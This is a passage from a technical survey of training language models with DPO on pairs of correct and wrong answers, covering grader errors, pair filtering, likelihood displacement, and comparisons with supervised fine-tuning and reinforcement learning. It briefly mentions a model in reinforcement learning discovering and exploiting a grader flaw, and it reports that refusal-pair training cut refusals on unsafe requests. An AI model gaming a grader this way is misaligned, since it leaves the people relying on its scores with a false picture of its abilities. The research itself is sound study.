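A wrong reference answer can also do less harm in reinforcement learning than in preference fine-tuning. If none of the sampled answers matches it, they all fail, and the question has no effect because no answer scores higher than the others. If a developer instead uses the reference as the chosen answer in a pair, a correct output becomes the rejected one. Sampling both answers from the model avoids this, because no pair can be built when no sampled answer matches the reference.

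Gupta and Joshi report that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections in reinforcement learning when *J* is the same. False rejections do more harm when pairs are made from failures, so advice about choosing a grader for reinforcement learning may be wrong for building pairs.

An advantage of fixed pairs is that the model writes no new answers for the grader during ordinary DPO, so it can't discover a flaw like the "python" one and exploit it more and more. Developers can also inspect the whole dataset before training.

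### Filtering the pairs

The simplest filter removes pairs that a separate scorer ranks in the opposite order. Djuhera and colleagues used a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, to compare it with a filter that keeps only the pairs with the largest margins between the two answers' reward scores. They trained two models and measured each on two collections of benchmarks. The first filter, with a reward model as the scorer, raised all four averages by 0.3 to 0.5 points, while the margin filter lowered them by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The margin filter kept only about 40% of the data, which may explain part of the drop, but a large margin still seems to be a poor reason to trust a pair.

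A second grader is a more natural filter for benchmark errors, and it needs to grade only the outputs that the first one failed. At the MATH-500 error rates given earlier, 48% of the outputs that the rule-based checker failed would be correct if the model had 90% accuracy. If the judge model then graded those outputs, and its mistakes were independent of the checker's, only about 19% of the outputs that both failed would be correct. The judge would also pass a third of the real errors, but losing those pairs is acceptable if there are plenty of others.

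In practice the gain would be smaller, because graders tend to misjudge the same difficult answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models together gave only about as much information as two independent votes. A checker and a judge probably share fewer errors than two judges do.

Another approach drops the pairs that the model keeps misordering during training. If most of the data are sound, the model learns the general pattern and a faulty pair stands out as an exception, provided that the check comes before the model has memorized it. Robust preference optimization (ROPO) does something similar without deleting anything. Its loss, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gives it, adds a bounded term to a scaled-down DPO loss:

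$$L_{\text{ROPO}} = a\,\sigma(-m) + g\,L_{\text{DPO}}$$

With the study's settings, *a* = 2 and *g* = 0.1, a pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.95 under DPO. The weight is highest near a margin of zero, where the model has no clear preference between the two answers, and falls as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. On the everyday plans without added noise, ROPO's win rate was 82.8%, about the same as DPO's 83.2%.

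All of these filters risk removing hard but correct pairs, which look much like faulty ones. Suppose the chosen answer calls a tool in 950 pairs and admits that no suitable tool is available in another 50. The model may learn to call tools everywhere and prefer the rejected answer in those 50 pairs. A filter would then remove the only pairs that could correct the habit.

Song and colleagues trained a model on the uncleaned HH-RLHF data and found that it reversed the recorded order in 59% of the confirmed errors but also in 29% of a clean sample. If those rates held throughout the data and 15% of all pairs were faulty, a filter that dropped every pair the model reversed would discard nearly three sound pairs for each faulty one.

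Graders also make more mistakes on harder problems. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which judged answers without a reference, rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A filter that requires such a verifier to approve the chosen answer would remove about half of the sound pairs from the hardest problems and keep almost all of those from the easiest.

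Djuhera and colleagues had a related problem when they combined the five public datasets. They first kept only pairs with well-written prompts and high-scoring chosen answers as well as a consistent order. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting 170,000 pairs instead of TuluDPO raised its overall average slightly, from 53.96 to 54.16, but lowered its scores in mathematics, coding and instruction following. They then added back 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 others, mostly by relaxing the quality thresholds, and the average rose to 56.04. The 17,000 pairs still had to pass the check on order, so the improvement came from loosening the other requirements.

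Developers can reduce these losses by applying a filter separately to each type and difficulty of question, so that it can't empty a whole category. They can also use the filter to decide which pairs a person should check first. In the tool example, a reviewer who saw the 50 misordered pairs together would quickly notice that they were correct.

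## What training on the pairs gains, compared with other methods

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, raised the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K from 55.6% to 81.6% by training it on pairs of its own correct and wrong solutions. Their method, Iterative RPO, works in rounds:

1. The model writes 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems.
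2. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer and sorts the solutions into correct and wrong. The dataset's human-written solution joins the correct ones, so every problem has at least one.
3. Each problem supplies ten pairs of a correct and a wrong solution. Problems without a wrong solution drop out. This leaves 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
4. The model trains on the pairs. The result writes the solutions for the next round and also serves as that round's frozen starting model.

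The loss is DPO with an extra term:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_+ \mid x)}{|y_+|}$$

Here |*y*₊| is the number of tokens in the chosen answer, and α, which Pang and colleagues set to 1, weights the extra term. That term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens.

Accuracy after each of the four rounds was 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so fresh samples from the improved model helped more than extra samples from the old one. The method also produces fewer pairs as the model improves, because a better model makes fewer mistakes to train against. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third.

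To see what the extra term contributed, Pang and colleagues trained the same model in other ways for a single round:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the reference solutions | 63.5% | not tested | not tested |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, mostly the model's own | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Plain DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
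| SFT on the chosen solutions, then plain DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the extra term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On both mathematics sets, plain DPO did worse than SFT on the chosen solutions, even though it also trained on the rejected ones. With the extra term, DPO beat SFT on all three sets, though by less than a point on MATH. On GSM8K, it scored 73.1% compared with 65.2% for SFT, and that gap of about eight points is the fair estimate of what the rejected solutions added. The final score of 81.6% can't be compared fairly with SFT because it took four rounds, and Pang and colleagues did not run SFT for four rounds.

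### How a correct answer loses probability

During plain DPO on GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less probable, especially when training started from the SFT model. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. With the extra term, the chosen solutions became more probable.

Suppose a model answers the question about the pens with $48 (correct) 30% of the time, $40 half of the time and something else 20% of the time. After training, those shares are 15%, 5% and 80%. If we treat each answer as a single text, the log-ratios are −0.69 for the chosen answer and −2.30 for the rejected one. At β = 0.1 the margin is 0.16, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.62 even though the model's accuracy has halved.

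The probability that the rejected answer loses in training has to go to other answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly every answer to the one the model was already most confident in. This helps correct a benchmark error if the most probable remaining answer is the correct one, but hurts if it is another common mistake.

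*Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) compared DPO, KTO and a third loss, NCA, on a 7-billion-parameter model, Eurus-7B. DPO made the chosen answers less probable than they were before training, while KTO and NCA made them more probable. The paper argues that this fall matters more in mathematics than in chat because most of the alternatives in mathematics are wrong. The three methods ranked in the same order by the final rewards of the chosen answers as by performance, with KTO first and DPO last, but three methods are too few to establish a correlation. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies, including one by Pang and colleagues, which found that DPO weakened mathematics or reasoning.

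Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced the fall in the preferred answer's probability, which they call likelihood displacement, with a single prompt and one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless, because the probability went to other spellings, such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose.

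The cause lies in how a model scores the next token. It has one vector for the text so far and one for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's score is the product of the two. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Here is an invented example with two numbers per token, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how ordinary it is as a reply:

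| Token | Vector | Starting probability | Change in score along "No" minus "Never", (−0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 60% | +0.5 |
| Never | (1.5, 0) | 5% | −0.75 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | 35% | +1.5 |

Subtracting one of "No" and "Never" from the other removes their shared negative meaning and leaves mostly ordinariness, which "Yes" shares. A token gains probability only if its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average across all tokens. That average is 0.79, and the score of "No" rises more slowly, so "No" loses probability.

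### Why similar answers make it worse

The same thing happens with whole answers. Write *g*₊ and *g*₋ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the model's parameters along *g*₊ − *g*₋, which changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_+) \propto |g_+|^2 - g_+ \cdot g_-, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_-) \propto g_+ \cdot g_- - |g_-|^2$$

The product *g*₊ · *g*₋ measures how far raising one answer also raises the other. When it exceeds |*g*₊|², the chosen answer falls. *ChainPrune* (2026) calls this coupling gradient entanglement, a name it takes from earlier work by Yuan and colleagues. Suppose |*g*₊|² is 1 and |*g*₋|² is 4:

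| Pair | *g*₊ · *g*₋ | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated answers | 0 | +1 | −4 | +5 |
| Similar answers | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |

The loss falls for both pairs, but only the unrelated pair makes the chosen answer more likely. If the two answers were identical, their gradients would cancel and the model would not change. Training can make the chosen answer less likely when the rejected answer resembles it and has the larger gradient. This probably explains why Pang and colleagues saw a steeper fall in the chosen answer's likelihood after SFT, since an answer's gradient shrinks as the answer becomes more likely.

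*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that training on correctness pairs is especially likely to suppress the many tokens that correct and incorrect solutions share. The order of each pair is certain, so the loss keeps pushing the rejected solution, including those shared tokens, towards zero probability.

Computing gradients for every pair is expensive, so Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper score from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes at each position of a text. With *H*₊ and *H*₋ for the sums of these vectors over the two answers, the score, called CHES, is

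$$\text{CHES} = H_+ \cdot H_- - |H_+|^2$$

The score has the same form as the condition above, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, selected at five levels of the score. The chosen answers lost more probability as the score rose, and in the lowest-scoring group they gained probability. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one, which is another argument against pairing a bare "$48" with a long failed solution.

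Similar wording turned out to be a poor predictor of whether the chosen answer's probability would fall. Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024 that pairs with a small edit distance cause the fall. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that they saw DPO lose accuracy on such pairs and added a term to the loss, in a method called Smaug, to keep the log-probabilities high. But when Razin and colleagues grouped pairs by edit distance, the chosen answers gained probability in almost every group. This helps explain how Huang and Goyal got good results from pairs with similar wording. So does the fact that they tested on chat, where many different answers are acceptable and a displaced answer is often replaced by an equally good one.

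A better warning sign is that both answers in a pair are of the same kind, such as two refusals. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe request in a set, then trained it to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. Training lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs of two refusals tended to have high CHES scores, as did pairs of two compliant answers, and training on either type alone also lowered the refusal rate.

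Tied pairs from false rejections have the same structure, with a correct answer on each side. Training on them may therefore make correct answers less likely in general, as well as teaching the model to prefer one notation to another. Nobody seems to have tested this on benchmark errors.

### Keeping the correct answer likely

The extra term in Iterative RPO works because its pull doesn't weaken as training goes on. For the similar answers in the table above, with β = 0.1, α = 1 and a chosen answer of 100 tokens, DPO lowers the chosen answer by 0.025 units at the first step (0.5 times β times the pair's weight of 0.5), while the term raises it by 0.01. DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows. The two are equal at a margin of about 1.4, and beyond that the term is stronger, so the chosen answer's probability rises.

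Pang and colleagues note that both answers in their pairs were already fairly likely under the model. They say it is unclear whether answers from other sources need the term. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses a similar term and reports little of the usual fall, but has no comparison run without the term.

A developer can also remove the pairs that cause the problem. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. The benefit disappeared when Razin and colleagues kept much more than 15% of the pairs. Most collections of benchmark errors are too small to lose 85% of their pairs, so adding the SFT term is usually more practical.

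Other remedies change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) introduces SquaredPO, which ties a chosen answer's probability more strongly to its starting value the further it falls. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass over the data went on losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Under DPO, therefore, measuring the chosen answers' probabilities after one pass gives a good idea of which will keep falling.

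Such measurements need a fixed point of comparison. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports likelihood displacement in a DPO run where the chosen answers' average reward fell to about +2 and the rejected answers' to −25. The reward is β times the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability before training, so +2 means the chosen answers were still more likely than before training. Their reward had fallen from a peak, which is less worrying than falling below zero.

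New losses may not help in general. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO once the results were corrected for the number of comparisons. Such a strict test can miss modest gains, but an eleven-point improvement like the one on GSM8K is not typical of new losses.

### What rejected answers add to supervised fine-tuning

SFT on correct solutions can also make incorrect ones more probable, a problem that training on pairs can address. When Pang and colleagues trained on the chosen solutions alone, the probability of the rejected solutions rose almost as much as that of the chosen ones, presumably because the two share so much text. Adding the rejected solutions to the loss separated the two probabilities.

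Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, measured the value of wrong solutions by asking how much more ordinary training data would give the same result. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions. Setlur and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of this data:

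| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| SFT on the stronger models' solutions | Baseline |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | As good as the baseline with twice the problems |
| Plain DPO on correct and wrong solutions | No better than the baseline |
| DPO with each wrong solution cut off after its first bad step | As good as the baseline with eight times the problems |

Training on the model's own correct solutions worked better than training on those of the stronger models, even with only one per problem. Setlur and colleagues explain that a model learns more easily from solutions in its own style and so memorizes less. But adding more of these solutions eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it raised the error rate. Some solutions reach the right answer despite a wrong or irrelevant step, and SFT teaches the model that step too. When Setlur and colleagues inserted such steps into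 correct solutions, a model trained on them did worse than the SFT model that had written the solutions.

The method in the last row of the table started with eight wrong solutions per problem. Sampling continuations from each step gave an estimate of how likely the model still was to reach the right answer. Each rejected answer was a wrong solution cut off at the first step where that chance was lowest. The chosen answer was a complete correct solution, so the two answers didn't share a beginning, unlike in Step-DPO.

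In the baseline, the error rate fell in proportion to *D*^−0.15 on GSM8K and *D*^−0.05 on MATH, where *D* is the number of problems, so eight times as many problems would mean only about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on MATH. Doubling the problems would mean 10% and 3% fewer. The comparison also leaves out computing time, and estimating the value of every step takes a great deal of sampling. The whole-solution pairs used the same plain DPO loss that had given Pang and colleagues disappointing results, and they might have done better with the extra term.

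### More reliable, but few new problems solved

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and DPO on a much larger set of tests. Its models answer a question by translating it into logical statements, which the program Z3 checks for contradictions. A teacher model produced the attempts used for training. SFT used the attempts that were correct and well supported by the logic. DPO then used those as chosen answers and used attempts that failed, or were correct but poorly supported, as rejected answers.

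They tested three sizes of model on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each problem:

| Model | Training | Correct per attempt | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| 4B | SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| 4B | SFT, then DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| 9B | None | 94.8% | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| 9B | SFT | 97.2% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
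| 9B | SFT, then DPO | 97.7% | 99.8% | 93.4% |
| 27B | None | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| 27B | SFT | 98.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 27B | SFT, then DPO | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.6% |

For the two smaller models, SFT provided most of the improvement. DPO then mainly made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve. After DPO, the 4B model solved 25 problems at least once that it had never solved after SFT alone, and no longer solved 8 that it had solved before. For the 9B model the numbers were 13 and 8, and for the 27B model 7 and 0. With only four attempts per problem, some of these changes must be luck. There was little left to gain, because many of the tests were multiple choice and the untrained models already solved at least 97% of the problems at least once in four attempts.

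DPO came after SFT, so the DPO models had also trained for longer than the SFT models. To test whether this mattered, Ganguly and colleagues gave a 4B model more SFT instead of DPO, using the same amount of computation, and tested it on 1,000 problems from five harder benchmarks. It solved 44.0% of the problems on all four attempts, compared with 43.9% for the DPO model and 40.9% for the original SFT model. The entire gain in consistency could therefore have come from longer training. The DPO model was still slightly better in accuracy per attempt (60.3% against 59.1%) and in problems solved at least once (71.8% against 70.0%).

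This is weaker evidence about benchmark errors than it looks, because the teacher generated the rejected attempts. Pairs built from the trained model's own failures might have produced a larger gain.

### Reinforcement learning on the same questions

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used pairs that are very close to the basic recipe for benchmark errors. The task was to answer factual questions briefly, without writing out any reasoning. The chosen answer was the reference answer, and the rejected one was the most frequent wrong answer among 16 samples from the model. They compared DPO on these pairs with three other methods:

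- SFT on the reference answers.
- Repeated SFT, where the model samples new answers in each round and trains on a correct one.
- Reinforcement learning, with groups of five sampled answers per question.

They removed test questions that asked about a fact in the training data. These are the averages for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Training | TriviaQA (10,802 test questions) | Natural Questions (3,300) | PopQA (8,689) | SimpleQA (2,192) |
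|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| SFT | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Repeated SFT | 59.5% | 29.7% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| DPO | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

Leaving out SimpleQA, where nothing helped, DPO added one point on average and reinforcement learning ten.

Most of that difference may have little to do with using pairs. The DPO pairs stayed fixed, while reinforcement learning drew new answers throughout its eight passes over the data. The chosen answers came from the dataset, not the model, and the loss was plain DPO, without the extra term that was crucial to Pang and colleagues' results. DPO barely improved accuracy even on the training questions, whereas SFT learned them quickly. The reference answers may have lost probability along with the rejected ones, which would explain this, but Yang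 and colleagues don't report the probabilities. DPO with the extra term and several rounds of new pairs would have been a much stronger competitor.

The grader mattered about as much as the training method. In the main experiment, a judge model decided which answers earned a reward, and reinforcement learning raised the average on Natural Questions from 24.8% to 39.1%. With exact match as the grader, the average rose to only 27.1%. Exact match marked too many correct answers wrong because their wording differed from the reference.

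Reinforcement learning also got most of its benefit from questions for which a single batch of samples would have contained no correct answer. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each training question beforehand. Questions with no correct answer among the 128 made up about 18% of the data, yet training on them alone achieved 83% of the full gain. The model occasionally answered these questions correctly during training, and reinforcement learning made those correct answers more likely. A developer who samples the model's answers only once and builds both sides of each pair from them would have to leave out nearly all of these questions.

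As in *Sequent-Prover*, training largely made the models more reliable. With 256 attempts per question, the original models found nearly as many correct answers as the trained ones. Reinforcement learning had mainly taken correct answers that the models rarely produced before and made them the most likely ones.

### Video moderation

In *VLM as Policy*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a model's mistakes to improve content moderation at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,562 labeled videos. They then had the model judge the same videos several times and paired each judgment that matched the label with one that didn't. They call this method mistake-oriented DPO.

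On 1,000 test videos, accuracy was 87.4% without the DPO stage and 92.4% with it. Judging from the precision and recall figures, the model with DPO flagged 11 harmless videos, down from 45, and missed 65 harmful ones, down from 81. With this many videos, a five-point change is too large to be chance. But Lu and colleagues don't report a comparison with a model that received the same amount of further SFT. The DPO stage also included pairs made from training examples that people had corrected, so it added new information as well as a new loss.

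Lu and colleagues kept using the method after launch. They collect videos where the model's decision conflicts with users' reactions, and people review them. If the model was wrong, its original response becomes the rejected answer and a new explanation with the right label becomes the chosen one. A few hundred examples are enough for a daily update.

### A failure with 92 pairs

*Enhancing biomarker based oncology trial matching using large language models* (Alkhoury, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results from a small set of pairs. The task was to read descriptions of cancer trials and list the genetic markers a patient must have (inclusion) or must not have (exclusion). The chosen answers were lists made by hand, and the rejected answers came from the 7-billion-parameter model being trained.

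The first set had 92 training pairs. For the second, GPT-4 wrote additional trial descriptions with their lists, which people then reviewed, bringing the total to 156. The scores below are F2, which combines precision (the share of listed markers that are right) with recall (the share of right markers that are listed) and gives recall more weight:

| Training | Inclusion | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
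| None | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 92 pairs | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 156 pairs | 0.90 | 0.93 |

After training on 92 pairs, the model listed too many markers. Its precision on inclusion fell from 1.00 to 0.65, while recall stayed at 0.97. Alkhoury and colleagues blame overfitting to a small dataset. The pairs may also have been flawed, because the article describes no check that the rejected outputs were wrong. The untrained model was almost perfect on inclusion, so in many pairs the two inclusion lists must have been equally good. Training on those pairs could only push the model towards or away from accidental differences.

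The larger set greatly improved exclusion but never brought inclusion back to its original level. The added pairs came from a different source, so we can't conclude that 92 pairs are too few and 156 are enough. The test set had only 50 trials, there was no comparison with SFT, and each model was trained once. Alkhoury and colleagues ran each finished model three times with identical results, which shows that its output is stable, but a second training run could still produce a different model.

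### Clinical tasks

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. They used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and each cell gives their scores in that order:

| Task (number of test cases) | Measure | No training | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (410) | Accuracy | 7%, 22% | 28%, 33% | 36%, 40% |
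| Summaries of discharge notes (300) | Rating from 1 to 5 | 4.11, 3.93 | 4.21, 3.98 | 4.34, 4.08 |
| Should a doctor or an assistant reply to a message? (200) | F1 | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.58, 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.74, 0.66 |
| Is the message urgent? (200) | F1 | 0.81, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.85 |
| Does the patient have a urinary infection? (200) | F1 | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 |

F1 weighs precision and recall equally. The article gives two different SFT scores for Mistral on the third task.

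DPO improved on SFT for both models in the first three tasks and for one model in the fourth. There was almost nothing left to improve after SFT on the infection task, which follows a simple written rule. Savage and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches associations between words, while rejected answers help a model recognize more complex patterns.

The experiment can't support that explanation, because the DPO models had trained for longer and there was no version with extra SFT. DPO also took two to four times as much computing time as SFT. For exam questions, the rejected answers were wrong options picked at random, and for summaries they came from an older model, Llama 2, so none were the trained model's own mistakes.

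The question of who should reply to a message is the clearest case. It has only two possible answers, so the chosen answer determines the rejected one, which adds no information. Llama 3's score still rose from 0.58 to 0.74. That gain must have come from the longer training, the different loss or the choice of training settings.

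## Unwanted habits learned from the pairs

DPO teaches a model whatever regularly separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. That difference should be correctness, but if the chosen answers are also longer, or are more often "yes" or a refusal to answer, the model can lower its loss by learning that habit instead.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure how well a single surface feature predicts the chosen answer. Take a feature *f* that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Guess that the answer with the list is the chosen one, and toss a coin if both answers or neither have one. The accuracy of this guess is

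$$A_f = P(\text{only the chosen answer has } f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{both or neither have } f)$$

The target is one half, where the feature gives no information. If the accuracy is below one half, reversing the guess brings it above.

Now suppose that one source writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, and that shares *p*₊ and *p*₋ of their answers have the feature. The guess is right outright with probability *p*₊(1 − *p*₋) and wrong outright with probability *p*₋(1 − *p*₊). These differ by *p*₊ − *p*₋, so the better of the two guesses has an accuracy of

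$$A_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_+ - p_-|$$

If 90% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones contain lists, guessing that answers with lists were chosen and those without were rejected is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two sources doesn't change that. An overall average can also hide the problem. Suppose half the questions are mathematics, where 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected answers have lists, and the other half are history, with the figures reversed. The same guess is then right half the time over the whole set, but reversing it for history makes it right 80% of the time in both subjects, and a model can easily tell mathematics from history.

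When the chosen answer is a reference answer and the rejected one is the model's own failure, the two come from different sources, and the model can learn any difference in style between them instead of learning what makes an answer correct. Sampling both answers from the same model removes most of these differences, except those that accompany wrong answers.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, on answers from many models, ranked by a judge, and its average on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When they kept the prompts but had one larger model write all the chosen answers and a smaller one write all the rejected answers, the score fell by 0.1 points, averaged over several such pairs of models. Using more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained, so the missing judge can't be the whole explanation.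 But Geng and colleagues got good results from a single pair of models when they trained a different model on other prompts, so this design doesn't always fail.

### A shifted threshold

In a yes-or-no task, a model can learn to favor one label as a shortcut. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Gupta, Kumar and Sinha, 2026) describes a system that decides whether a social media post is polarized, for example because it vilifies, stereotypes or dismisses a group. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fills in a short checklist about the post and then labels it. After SFT, it missed about half of the polarized posts, so the team used DPO to correct this.

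They sampled several answers to each training post and ranked correct answers above false alarms, and false alarms above misses. They argue that a missed post may spread unchecked, whereas a moderator can reverse a false alarm. On 160 development posts, recall rose from 0.51 to 0.78 and precision fell from 0.83 to 0.71. Misses fell from 29 to 13, but false alarms rose from 6 to 19, so total errors fell only from 35 to 32.

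The ranking of false alarms above misses can't have caused this shift. Every wrong answer to a polarized post is a miss, and every wrong answer to any other post is a false alarm, so the two never appear in the same pair. The mix of posts can shift the threshold, though. The two answers in a pair have opposite labels, so if "polarized" is the chosen label in 80% of pairs, a model can get 80% of them right without reading the posts, by always preferring "polarized". If the pairs had been built in proportion to the development errors, "polarized" would have been the chosen label in 29 of every 35.

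After the competition, Gupta and colleagues trained on the full training set and tried two sets of pairs. They started with 721 and removed duplicates and pairs whose answers differed too much in length, which left 330. These are the results on the 1,452 test posts, where macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels:

| Training | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
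| SFT | 158 | 137 | 295 | 0.780 |
| SFT, then DPO on 330 filtered pairs | 132 | 155 | 287 | 0.789 |
| SFT, then DPO on 721 unfiltered pairs | 64 | 274 | 338 | 0.764 |

A one-sided mix of pairs, or more training on the same tendency, fits the poor result with 721 pairs better than noise, which is Gupta and colleagues' explanation. Random noise would have weakened the training, but the model moved a long way in one direction.

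A later experiment moved the threshold the other way. It used a different model, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, and 299 pairs, of which 62% corrected false alarms and 38% corrected misses. Precision rose from 0.719 to 0.736 and recall fell from 0.827 to 0.809. The threshold moved in the same direction at all nine values of β tested. The mix of pairs isn't the only influence, though. With an older set of pairs, reducing the share that corrected false alarms from 73% to 59% left recall between 0.74 and 0.78, with no clear trend.

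The best of the nine runs had a macro-F1 of 0.816, compared with 0.810 after SFT, but it was identified by its score on the test set itself, and three of the nine runs did worse than SFT. The earlier competition entry scored 0.766 and came 52nd of 60. Better pairs alone can't explain the improvement since then, because the later model was larger and the training labels had changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human reviewers had rechecked 3,178 labels and revised 196 of them (6.2%), which increased the share of polarized posts.

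In another comparison, a model trained to give only the label fell from 0.781 to 0.699 after DPO, while the one trained to fill in the checklist rose from 0.771 to 0.789. The format of the pairs may explain the difference, because both models were trained on pairs in the checklist format, which the label-only model had never learned to write. A fair test of whether DPO needs written reasoning would have given the label-only model pairs of bare labels.

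To prevent an unintended shift, developers can count how often each label is the chosen one, start with equal numbers, and adjust the mix while tracking misses and false alarms on development data. If the only aim is to reduce misses, a simpler method needs no pairs. The model already gives each label a probability, so developers can flag a post when the probability of "polarized" passes, say, 30% instead of 50%. DPO is worth using only if it misses fewer polarized posts than this method at the same number of false alarms.

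### Length and amount

When the answer is a list, the number of items can reveal which answer is the chosen one. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) trained models to read two accounts of the same event and copy out the clauses that agree, the clauses that conflict, and those that appear in only one account. The chosen answer was the reference list, and the rejected one was usually a list from a weak model, Llama-3.2-1B. If the weak model mostly left out clauses, the reference list would nearly always be longer, and training could teach the model to list more clauses whether or not they belonged.

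Hossain and Karmaker therefore sorted the rejected lists by type of error. An omission leaves out correct items, an addition includes wrong ones, and a replacement swaps correct items for wrong ones while keeping the list about the same length. For omissions and additions from the weak model, the list could differ from the reference by at most a quarter of its items or one item, whichever was more. When the weak model produced no suitable error, they made one by altering the reference with clauses from the same two accounts. For example, a false "conflict" might pair two clauses that agree.

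They set a target mix for each task. The last column applies Curci and colleagues' formula to it, counting replacements as ties:

| Task | Replacements | Omissions | Additions | Accuracy of guessing from the number of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing clauses | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Conflicting clauses | 45% | 15% | 40% | 62.5% (guess the shorter list) |
| Clauses in one account only | 55% | 30% | 15% | 57.5% (guess the longer list) |

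Only the first task is fully balanced. On conflicting clauses, where the mix favors shorter lists, three of the four models scored lower after DPO than with prompting alone. That imbalance may have contributed, but Hossain and Karmaker offer another explanation, that lists differing in only a few items give DPO a weak signal. They didn't train on unbalanced pairs for comparison, so the benefit of balancing is unmeasured. Balancing wasn't enough to make DPO competitive with SFT on the reference lists. On agreeing clauses, Qwen3-8B scored 40.7 with prompting, 46.3 after DPO and 60.0 after SFT.

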